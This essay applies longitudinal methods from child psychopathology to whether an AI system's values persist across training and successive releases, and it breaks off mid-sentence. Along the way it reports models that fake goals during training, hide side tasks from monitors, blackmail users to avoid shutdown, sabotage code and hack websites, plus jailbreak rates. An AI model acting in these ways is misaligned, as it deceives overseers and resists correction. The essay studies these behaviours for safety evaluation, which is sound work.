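# Tracking drift in an AI system's motivations with longitudinal methods from child psychopathology

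## The claim that early-checked values persist, and the methods borrowed to test it

Longitudinal methods are statistical techniques for analysing repeated measurements of the same individuals over time. Psychologists who study children use them to tell a passing difficulty from the start of a lasting disorder. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They test what a system favours while it is still fairly weak, then train it further or build a larger successor, and they need some reason to believe that the values they found will persist. How well longitudinal methods can justify that belief depends partly on how AI systems are created.

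### From text prediction to a finished model

These systems are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a mathematical structure with very many adjustable connections. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* explains that the connections start out random, and that training adjusts them in trillions of small steps as the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that can continue almost any document but has no fixed role or manner.

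Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with good answers and adjust its connections until its answers resemble them. In preference optimization, they use pairs of answers to the same request and make the model more likely to give the kind a rater preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A grader scores each attempt, and the procedure strengthens whatever produced high scores. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A training run is a complete course of training from one starting point with one random seed.

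These stages do not contribute equally. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) compared four checkpoints from each of two openly published model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimization, and the final version. Each checkpoint was given 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a lucky number, each with 100 different opening phrases. The answers changed abruptly with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages continued to concentrate them on fewer options. These tasks do not measure values, but the result is a good reason to ask at which stage a developer ran a test.

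Later the developer builds a successor, usually with more computing power, more data and a revised training method. The successor may start from the same base model or a new one. If the base model is new, none of the old network's weights carry over, so any continuity has to come from the data and the methods.

Developers have reason to check a system's values early, while it is weak, because it can do little damage if its values turn out badly and it is poor at concealment. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, described a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the model reasoned in writing before acting, it could not keep from mentioning the side task. The company expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its tests on purpose. Carlsmith's *Scheming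 AIs* (2023) gives similar advice on theoretical grounds. It recommends shaping a model's goals before the model understands that it is in training, because after that it can pretend to have the goals its developers want. The drawback of checking early is that the results are most trustworthy for weak systems, which matter least.

### What the persistence claim says

A test records expressed values, meaning what a system's answers and actions favour during the test. Developers care about motivation, the standing internal cause that explains what a system pursues across situations, which people infer rather than observe directly. *Scheming AIs* gives an example of the difference. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. A model that wants coins for the next ten minutes and a model that wants coins for all time may earn exactly the same reward, in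 which case their scores from those ten minutes can't be used to tell them apart.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 makes the same distinction. It defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", one that need not be observable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On that view, a change in a test score is only a symptom, and the concern is drift, a change in the motivation itself over training or scale.

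The persistence claim holds that values found acceptable at low capability will still hold after further training or scaling. A little notation shows what it takes to get there. Let m(t) stand for a system's motivation at stage t of its development and y(t) for its score on a test of values. Then

y(t) = f_t(m(t)) + e(t),

where f_t is the way the test turns motivation into a score at that stage and e(t) is chance error. A developer has scores from stages t_0 to t_n and wants to know m(T) at some later stage T. The inference needs four conditions:

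1. The early test measured the motivation. The score y(t_0) must reflect m(t_0) and not, say, imitation of polite text or reward-seeking, which is acting on what one believes the grader rewards.
2. Later tests measure the same thing. The function f_t must stay the same from stage to stage. If it shifts, a flat line of scores can hide drift, and a steady motivation can produce a moving line. Child psychologists know the difficulty well, since one disposition can show itself in different behaviour at different ages (heterotypic continuity).
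3. No unobserved change occurs between measurements. A round of fine-tuning after the last test would escape the record, and so would a change that appears and fades between two checkpoints.
4. The pattern extends beyond the range observed. T lies outside the interval from t_0 to t_n, so somebody has to say why the course so far should continue.

Better tests and more frequent checkpoints help with everything on this list except extrapolating to T. Extrapolation requires some account of what makes motivation change, so some researchers try to predict values from the training process itself, an approach called developmental cognitive interpretability.

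### Developers who argue from earlier models

Anthropic has reasoned this way in public since 2025. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, had been used so widely that any coherent pursuit of bad goals would probably have left warning signs, and none had appeared. The new model, Claude Opus 4.6, resembled Opus 4.5 in training and capability, so Anthropic thought a dramatic difference in alignment was unlikely and expected that it would have caught a smaller one.

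In the same report, Anthropic wrote that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. It requires a similar predecessor that is not dramatically less capable and that has a clean record under close scrutiny. Anthropic also acknowledged that poisoned training data could alter alignment even between two equally capable models, which would violate the third condition. And a model that had decided it could not risk getting caught might behave well for months after release, though Anthropic considered this very unlikely to arise without some earlier, clumsier failure revealing it.

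METR, an independent evaluation organisation, read an unredacted version and was less sure about the resemblance. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that scale and training had plausibly changed too much between the two models for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It classed this as a minor issue and agreed that a model from Anthropic's current process was unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. Part of METR's confidence in the overall verdict came from Opus 4.6 itself, which had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

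Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, called this reasoning the "continuity argument". It still counted the argument as some evidence, but gave it less weight than before because capability had jumped more than between previous releases. It also noted that Anthropic's attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose had used much weaker systems, so their lessons might not carry over. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

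Those disclosures bear on a premise the whole argument needs, that someone would have noticed any warning signs. A lack of recorded warning signs is only as informative as the monitoring was thorough. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic learned of this only from a retrospective review.

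In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic set out when its case for Opus 4 would stop applying. It wrote that alignment "is very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs at least a partial new audit. The exception is a small patch that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that nobody expects to change alignment. The case also comes into doubt if a successor's reasoning improves by as much as three months of early-2025 progress, if it goes through five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes, or if its pretraining brings gains equal to a fivefold increase in compute. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed within these limits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The limits put numbers on the fourth condition, and longitudinal data could in principle replace these round figures with an estimated rate of drift.

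### Whether values settle early

If values became fixed at some point in training, it would be much easier to extrapolate from early checks. The best-known argument that they might is the goal-guarding hypothesis, which *Scheming AIs* examines. A model that understands its training and wants to keep its present goals could deliberately perform well so that training changes them little. This mechanism would protect bad goals as well as good ones and produce good scores in both cases, so a developer could not tell from the scores which goals had persisted. There is little evidence for it in existing systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a study of twenty-five frontier models in which a robust motive of this kind was clearest in only one.

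Early values could also persist without any strategy on the model's part. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that a model's identity traits consolidate during training and then persist through further fine-tuning, or through the training of a smaller "student" model on its outputs, unless someone deliberately targets them. It proposes measuring the traits before and after such a process to see whether they keep, for instance, more than 80% of their earlier strength. If training that didn't target the traits easily erased them, the prediction would be refuted.

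Some findings fit the claim that values checked early persist. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models took on contested topics and found large, rapid shifts very early in supervised fine-tuning, followed by minimal change under three methods of preference optimization. The later stability may mean that the values had become hard to change, or only that the later data gave the models little reason to change them. To tell which, an experimenter has to try to change the values.

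Several groups have tested whether a model's values persist through further training, and the values usually change. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work by Ji and colleagues in which additional fine-tuning rapidly erased fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour from pretraining proved far more robust. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested that contrast by instilling values from the first text a model saw. The experimenters then trained each finished model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to values. Every model's scores fell on two value tests, though models given the early start still scored higher than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) fell sharply with or without the early start. The success rate of one direct attack rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of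 the original safety samples brought the rate back to about 2%.

Training on harmful data is a harsher test of whether values persist. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models of the same kind on harmful data, one that had gone through reinforcement learning for beneficial traits and one from before that stage. The treated model lost much less on three broad alignment tests (0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 points) than the untreated one (0.36, 0.46 and 0.27). But the untreated model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

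*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports the widest spread of outcomes. Its small networks first learned a norm of conduct from humans, then entered a setting that rewarded only task completion. In some networks, the probability of violating the norm rose from below 0.007 to 0.999 within 500 rounds. In a network that kept rehearsing its earlier experience, it stayed at 0.0001 or below. Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that values become permanently fixed. How long values last depends on what training comes next and whether it still includes the earlier lessons, so anyone claiming that values persist has to specify which later training the claim covers.

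### What the study of children offers

Developmental psychopathology is the study of how psychological disorders arise, change and sometimes disappear as a person grows up. Its central idea is that researchers learn more from the course of a behaviour, and the age at which it appears, than from a single observation. Many one-year-olds bite other children, for example, but biting is a serious concern in a twenty-year-old. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the ordinary course of development, so the field charts how most children change with age and then looks for departures.

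Researchers in child psychopathology also learned to follow the same children over time, because comparing different children of different ages can mislead. Brain-imaging studies that made such comparisons suggested that the connection between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, which is important for controlling emotion, switches from positive to negative during adolescence. A later study that scanned the same young people repeatedly found no consistent change.

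We should not expect these methods to predict outcomes very well. Freud remarked in 1920 that a life looks like an unbroken chain when traced back from its outcome, but that the same facts read forwards could have led somewhere else. Follow-up research mostly supports this view. With some exceptions, the links between early factors and later outcomes are small to modest.

Researchers have already compared training a model to raising a child. *Alignment by Socialization* uses the comparison in both its title and its design, in which conduct is first learned among people and then tested away from them. Others have turned it into a training sequence of early character formation, then failure and repair, then trials under pressure. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models change during training, prefers a comparison with evolution. In an interview with Quanta Magazine,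 she argues that small early events can permanently alter how a network develops, and that some structures inside a finished network may be leftovers with no present use. Both analogies suggest studying a model's training history as well as the finished model.

Three families of tools from the child literature could do that for values. A growth-curve model estimates how fast a trait changes and how much individuals differ, by giving each individual a starting level and a rate of change drawn from a population distribution. A latent-class trajectory model sorts individuals into a few unobserved groups that follow different typical courses, such as children whose aggression fades and children whose aggression lasts. An early-warning model uses present signs to predict a later bad outcome or an approaching abrupt change. All of them work best with many individuals, each measured many times.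 Child researchers can recruit families, but AI researchers depend on what companies release. Saphra notes that companies seldom share intermediate checkpoints and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

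## What is followed over time: training runs, model families and releases

A study of child development follows many children and arranges their scores by age. Researchers who study AI systems have to decide what counts as one system and how to measure its age, which are already clear for children. Those choices determine which questions the study can answer about whether values last.

### Choosing an individual and a time axis

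A single training run is the closest match to a child, because it adjusts the connections of the same network from start to finish. Researchers can get many comparable individuals by repeating one recipe (the data, architecture and training settings) with different random seeds. They can also follow a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains with the same recipe, or a product line, which is a series of releases under one brand name, such as Claude Opus.

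Training runs differ enough to count as individuals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 25 data recipes, each pretrained with three seeds. Which safety failures a model showed depended much more on its pretraining run than on its data, though the overall failure rate depended strongly on the data.

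Time can be measured in training steps, computing power, capability scores or release dates. Training steps put the checkpoints of one run in exact order, but they are a poor basis for comparing runs. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in much the same order (the average rank correlation between two models was 0.81), but at different points in training. Two models with equal capability scores may therefore be at a more similar stage than two models with equal step counts, much as a paediatrician can learn more from a child's milestones than from the child's age. The orders no longer agreed when the team judged each model against its own best performance, so measuring time by capability depends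 on how the milestones are set. Computing power is harder to interpret, since a developer can use it to train a larger network or to train on more text.

| Individual | Time axis | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Training steps | When did this network's expressed values change, and did they settle? |
| One training run | Capability score | Did its expressed values change as it became more capable? |
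| Several seeds of one recipe | Training steps | How much does the course differ by chance? |
| Model family | Size or compute | What does the same recipe produce at a larger scale? |
| Product line | Release date | What did users of this brand get, and when? |
| Product line | Capability score | Do the more capable releases score differently? |

A developer who plans to continue training a model needs evidence about training runs, while one who plans a larger model needs evidence about model families or product lines. In families and product lines, the early and later measurements often come from different networks.

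### Three designs

Testing successive checkpoints of one run, as *Value Drifts* did, is strictly longitudinal because every test measures the same individual. Testing models of several sizes at one moment is cross-sectional, like testing five-, ten- and fifteen-year-olds on the same afternoon, since a model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable connections) never grows into one with 70 billion. Testing successive releases is like testing a school's new pupils every September, which shows how one intake differs from the next but not how any pupil changed.

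Suppose individual i has the following score at stage t:

y_i(t) = g(t) + u_i + e_i(t)

Here g(t) is the course typical of all individuals, u_i is a lasting peculiarity of this one, and e_i(t) is chance error. Subtracting an early score from a later one in the same run gives

y_i(t_2) − y_i(t_1) = [g(t_2) − g(t_1)] + [e_i(t_2) − e_i(t_1)],

and the peculiarity cancels out. If the later score comes from a different model j, the difference contains an extra term, u_j − u_i. With only one model at each size or release, nobody can tell that term apart from real change. There is an exception for product lines. Developers sometimes make a release by training the previous one further, and the two are then checkpoints of one individual, though outsiders may have no way to know.

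The strict design does not always suit the question best. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) measured the models' development over time in two ways. In one, the team followed three runs step by step as each went through the same 24 million words of conversation with children twenty times. In the other, the team trained 180 separate models, ten on each of 18 datasets ranging from 0.5 million to 24 million words, and ordered them by dataset size. The separate models come closer to a child's growing experience because a child hears new sentences every day, even though each point in that series is a different network.

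Comparisons between model sizes are easiest to interpret when nothing else differs. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which examined how well models distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, tested checkpoints of one model and also five networks ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The smaller networks were GPT-2 models from 2019 and the larger ones were Llama 3 models from 2024, so they differed in age and model family as well as size.

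The research institute Ai2 controlled more of these differences in a family of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), Ai2 trained all five with the same three-stage recipe, and a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. The larger models also trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens (word pieces) to 5.07 trillion in pretraining, so the line shows the joint effect of size and data. The benchmarks covered skills such as reading, mathematics and coding, so the result does not show whether values follow a similarly smooth trend.

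### When size, date and recipe move together

Researchers who compare people of different ages face the age, period and cohort problem. A difference between ten-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds may come from age, from the period (the year of the test) or from the cohort (the year of birth, and what growing up was like for children born then). Because age equals period minus cohort, the three cannot vary independently. Take a model with the effects

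score = a × age + p × period + c × cohort.

Adding any number k to a and c, and subtracting it from p, leaves every predicted score unchanged, so more data of the same kind cannot show which set of effects is right.

For AI models, size takes the place of age, release date that of period, and training recipe that of cohort. Consider an invented product line:

| Release | Parameters (billions) | Year | Recipe | Score on a values test |
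|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2023 | 1 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 2024 | 2 | 65 |
| C | 30 | 2025 | 3 | 70 |
| D | 40 | 2026 | 4 | 75 |

The score rises by 5 points with each release. The cause might be the extra 10 billion parameters, the extra year, the new recipe, or any combination of effects that adds up to 5 points. In one alarming combination, each extra 10 billion parameters lowers the score by 5 points and each new recipe raises it by 10. All of these explanations fit the four scores perfectly, but they predict different scores for later models. Suppose that in 2027 the developer keeps recipe 4 and builds a model with 80 billion parameters. It will score 95 if size explains the trend, 80 if the date does and 75 if the recipe does. Under the alarming combination, it will score 55, lower than any release so far.

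A child's birth year and the year of the test determine the child's age. Larger models get newer recipes only because of developers' habits, so developers can deliberately vary size and recipe separately. In the invented case, they could train a 10-billion-parameter model on recipe 4 in 2026. A score of 60 would point to size, 75 to the date or the recipe, and 90 to the alarming combination.

Outsiders can't commission such a model, but they can collect many existing ones, which helps if the collection includes small and large models from the same years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gathered more than 400 models to separate improvements in method from increases in scale. Only about 231 had the necessary information on date, size, training data and prediction accuracy. A similar study of values would need the same information, plus the results of a values test on every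 model.

### What changes from one release to the next

Even when nobody can say why scores changed, it is useful to know by how much. In an audit from July, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations from each of four open product lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They drew a fixed basket of 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety. Every model answered the same questions under three prompt templates: a plain question, one with an added role instruction, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The team averaged each model's scores over the templates and then calculated

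mean change = (1/40) × Σ |later generation's score − earlier generation's score|,

where the 40 comparisons come from four lines, five benchmarks and two transitions per line.

The mean change was 8.00 percentage points. It stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points when the team left out one benchmark or one product line at a time, counted unreadable answers as wrong, or dropped the tests with many unreadable answers. In a simulation where the models' true accuracy never changed, chance alone produced a mean change of 2.22 points. Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons, so later generations did not consistently improve. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

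The audit does not identify causes, because data, training method, prompt format and sometimes model size changed together. The mean change was 7.68 points where size stayed constant and 8.54 where it changed. One of the eight transitions was a comparison of sizes, because Yi-1.5 6B and Yi-1.5 9B came out at the same time under the same version number. Their scores still differed by about 9 points on average.

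Fan and colleagues conclude only that nobody should assume a trust score for a named open product line carries over to later generations without a new measurement. They tested no models larger than 12 billion parameters, used altered versions of four of the five benchmarks, and did not keep the individual answers that a stricter statistical test would need. They decline to extend the result to commercial systems or to say how many months a score stays valid. The audit is a good reason not to reuse an old score for a new generation, but a change in these scores does not necessarily mean a change in motivation.

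Identical results across several releases do not guarantee the same result in the next one either. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all left out every test function when they worked on a program in the language Rust, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. This example concerns a coding habit rather than a value.

Commercial products can also change between named releases, so some researchers sample them by calendar date. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real regulatory changes. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved increasingly to the right, slightly overall and more for certain topics and models. They also became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new versions, which suggests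 that much of the movement came from one model replacing another. If so, the weekly scores track changes in each company's products, and the individual models may not have drifted at all.

Sampling more often makes such replacements easier to see. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models on more than 100 days and found both sudden shifts and irregular variation in the models' answers.

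### Missing observations

Every long study of children loses some of them because families move away or lose interest. This does the most harm when it is related to the outcome, for instance if the children who develop serious problems are the ones who drop out. Researchers can correct for dropout that depends only on things they have recorded, such as family income, but if it depends on an outcome they never saw, they have to rely on assumptions they cannot check.

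Training runs can be missing from a study because they were abandoned when the models behaved badly. Suppose a developer starts ten runs, stops three for this reason, and releases the other seven. Outsiders who study the released models will find no bad runs, although the true rate was 30%. A child researcher has a list of the families who enrolled, but outsiders usually have no list of the runs a company started. Unreleased checkpoints are less of a problem if the developer publishes on a fixed schedule, say every thousand steps, because the schedule doesn't depend on the model's values. A developer who publishes only the best-behaved checkpoint introduces the same bias as one who discards bad runs.

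Products also become unavailable, as Grok 3 has, and researchers can then no longer ask them new questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could compare Grok 4.3 with its predecessor Grok 3 only because the author had kept conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that if nobody asked a product a question at the time, researchers cannot find out later how it would have answered. They recommend automated questioning every day or week. Their weekly system recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025 that was gone a week later. Two tests a month apart could easily have missed it.

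The newest models matter most for the persistence claim but have the shortest records. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) grouped models by release year to study how long scientists used them. It had seven years of observations for the 2019 models and three for the 2023 models.

Silently updated products have no real counterpart among children who leave a study. It is more as if a different child had come to the appointment under the same name. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to rate 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms. Three services changed during the month with little or no visible sign:

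- Mistral's average confidence in its ratings of the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale when the company moved the account to a new interface.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested on the six days when it gave a later date for the end of its training data.
- Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral ratings on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev found no documented cause.

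Most of the change in Mistral's answers happened in a single step, although the drift looked steady on a graph of disagreement against the number of days between answers.

A model's measured behaviour can depend on the interface as well as the test date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long simulated conversations with two ChatGPT models and scored the replies for behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface, which researchers normally use, as on the public website. When the team tested the same model name through the programming interface on two dates, two months apart, the behaviour reversed completely.

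Before calling such a difference drift, researchers need to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, and a real change has to be larger than that. In Vasilyev's data, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because the questions came in a new order.

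### Open models that publish checkpoints

A downloaded checkpoint avoids silent updates, because the developer cannot alter a copy on someone else's computer. As of December 2026, researchers can choose among several sources:

- Olmicro has the densest record. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across its five sizes, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.
- The larger OLMo models come from the same institute. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announced the release of the whole development process along with the finished models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints from successive post-training stages for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters.
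- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release of major intermediate checkpoints and one for each post-training stage.
- The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, for a model with 16 billion parameters.
- Pythia, from 2023, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal are older, but Liu and colleagues still found their pretraining checkpoints close enough together to use.

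These records have the fewest checkpoints where values change most. Olmicro's checkpoints all come from before post-training, and saving one at the end of each post-training stage gives only three or four points. The rapid shifts that *Value Drifts* found early in supervised fine-tuning would fall between two of them. If a developer also publishes data and code, researchers can fill such gaps by resuming training from a checkpoint and saving more often. For repeated runs, they can use DataDecide, the collection that Chang and colleagues used, which has three seeds for each recipe at 1 billion parameters. Ruling out a rare bad trajectory would take many more seeds.

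## Whether one test measures the same motivation at every capability level

The persistence claim requires later tests to measure the same thing as early ones, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Measurements of height meet it because a centimetre is the same length at every age. Tests of values may not, but psychologists have ways to check whether they do, and some remedies if they don't.

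### What has to stay the same

Psychologists commonly relate a trait to the score on a single test item with the equation

y = ν + λη + ε,

where y is the score, η is the trait and ε is chance error. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept ν is the expected score when the trait is at zero. In a test of an AI system's values, the trait would be a motivation, such as concern for honesty, and an item might be a task in which the system could gain by lying.

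Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a general definition that comes from the psychometrician William Meredith. A test is invariant if

F(y | η, g) = F(y | η),

which means that among individuals with the same amount of the trait, the distribution F of scores does not depend on their group g. For children the groups might be ages, and for AI systems they would be capability levels. Researchers usually check for invariance in three steps of increasing strictness:

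| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits, and which items measure each | Only the general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How strongly the trait goes together with other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts ν | Average levels of the trait |

The persistence claim compares the level of a motivation at two stages, so it needs scalar invariance. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns that configural and metric invariance are not enough for comparing averages. Lin adds that researchers may need to establish invariance before interpreting a difference between two model versions as a difference in the trait.

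To run the check, researchers fit the equation to all groups at once, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, and see whether the fit gets worse. *Psychometric validation of the persian short form* did this for a questionnaire on children's physical literacy, comparing ages four to eight with ages eight to twelve. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the fit was 0.996 with nothing forced to be equal, 0.993 with equal loadings, and 0.995 with equal thresholds, which replace intercepts when the answers are ratings. The fit hardly changed, so the two age groups' scores are comparable.

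### A moving score without drift, and drift without a moving score

Suppose a system's motivation is 1, and the item has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.2. Ignoring chance error, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0. Further training then makes the system hedge its answers, which lowers the intercept to −0.2. The score falls by 40%, to 0.6, even though the motivation is still 1.

The reverse case is more dangerous. The score stays at 1.0 if the motivation falls by half while further training teaches the system to sound more principled, raising the intercept to 0.6.

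| Stage | Intercept | Loading | Motivation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later test, no drift | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Later test, hidden drift | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Using several items helps if only some of them change. When one intercept moves and the others hold still, that item stands out, because a real change in motivation would have moved every item in proportion to its loading. But several items cannot expose a change that affects all of them together. Add any number c to the motivation and subtract λc from each item's intercept, and every expected score stays where it was:

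(ν − λc) + λ(η + c) = ν + λη.

Researchers cannot tell drift from a general shift in how the system answers using the scores alone. They have to assume that at least some items kept their meaning, and they need a reason other than the scores to assume this.

### One disposition, different behaviour

The right test items change as children grow because of heterotypic continuity, where one disposition appears as different behaviour at different ages. Externalizing problems, which include disinhibition and antagonism, often appear in early childhood as hitting and other open aggression. Later they more often appear as rule-breaking, substance use or aggression through relationships, such as excluding a classmate, so a teenager who no longer hits anyone may still have externalizing problems.

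Some researchers use the term "heterotypic continuity" for a different pattern, in which one kind of problem predicts another. Obsuth, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Patterns of Homotypic and Heterotypic Continuity*, followed 1,571 children in Zurich from age 7 to 15 and found that symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) predicted later aggression and rule-breaking, but not the other way round. The ADHD symptoms may have led to the later problems without a single disposition causing both. This difference matters when predicting later behaviour from an early disposition.

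AI systems offer a possible parallel. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A test that counted only blackmail would have missed these behaviours. But the two reports covered different models in different scenarios, so nobody can say whether the same disposition caused the old and new misconduct.

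### Developmental scaling

*Studying Development of Psychopathology Using Changing Measures to Account for Heterotypic Continuity* (Petersen, Demko and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to choose items for a longitudinal study. For example, biting might be a valid sign of externalizing problems only in young children, drug use only in teenagers, and disobedience at both ages.

- The common-items approach asks only about disobedience, so it misses whatever is specific to an age.
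- The extension approach asks about all three at every age, and so counts items that mean little or nothing at some ages.
- The construct-valid approach asks about biting and disobedience first, then about disobedience and drug use.

Nearly all long-term studies of children's disorders keep the same items throughout, which rules out the construct-valid approach. This can mean discarding many items. Richards, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Continuity of Psychopathology Throughout Adolescence and Young Adulthood*, studied 2,228 Dutch participants from age 11 to 26 and dropped 14 items from the youth form and 35 from the adult form because they had no match on the other form. They planned to establish invariance across the six waves, but the statistical models did not converge, so they continued without establishing it.

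The construct-valid approach has a problem of its own, since a score of 10 on one set of items is not comparable to a score of 10 on another. Developmental scaling solves this by using the shared items as a link. In a simple version, researchers estimate each item's severity, meaning how much of the trait a child typically has before a parent reports the behaviour. They do this separately at each age, with zero set at that age group's average. Suppose three shared items have these severities:

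| Shared item | Severity, younger group | Severity, older group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

If the items kept their meaning, the older group's average must be 0.8 lower on the younger group's scale. Researchers then subtract 0.8 from every older child's score, including the part from items only older children answered. If the third item had shifted by 1.5 instead, they would suspect that its meaning had changed and stop using it as a link. If all three items had changed in meaning by the same amount, researchers using this method would mistake this for a change in the children.

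Petersen and colleagues tested the method on 231 children at seven timepoints from age 3 to 7.5. Mothers, fathers and teachers or other caregivers rated the children's behaviour, using one form up to about age 5 and another from age 6. The parents' forms had 24 and 35 externalizing items, and only seven appeared on both. Parents also answered the items meant for the other age, which let the team compare all three approaches on the same children. The team scored each set of items by simple averaging, and also scored the construct-valid items by developmental scaling, with age 3 as the reference. Their statistical model allowed some items to work differently at different ages.

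As an outside standard, trained researchers watched each child for about five hours per timepoint and rated compliance and attention. A good measure of externalizing problems should correlate negatively with both:

| Items and scoring | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Extension, averaged | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Common items, averaged | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Construct-valid, averaged | −0.22 | −0.24 |
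| Construct-valid, developmental scaling | −0.25 | −0.28 |

Most of the gain came from choosing suitable items. Scaling them added a little more, which was statistically significant for attention but not for compliance. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variance in observed attention. Petersen and colleagues attribute this low figure partly to the observations being an imperfect standard.

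The choice of method also affected which children seemed to improve. When the team sorted children by whether their problems lasted or faded, the common-items and extension approaches put many in a different group than the developmentally scaled scores did. The team counted these as errors but had no independent record of which children had really improved. Developmental scaling also needs enough items shared between forms. For thought-disordered problems, the two parent forms shared only one item, so the link between them is weak.

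### What questionnaires measure in language models

Researchers have given language models many questionnaires written for people, and the results suggest that the scores often reflect a habit of answering. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on a 300-item personality inventory and 24 measures of risk preference. They described each answer as

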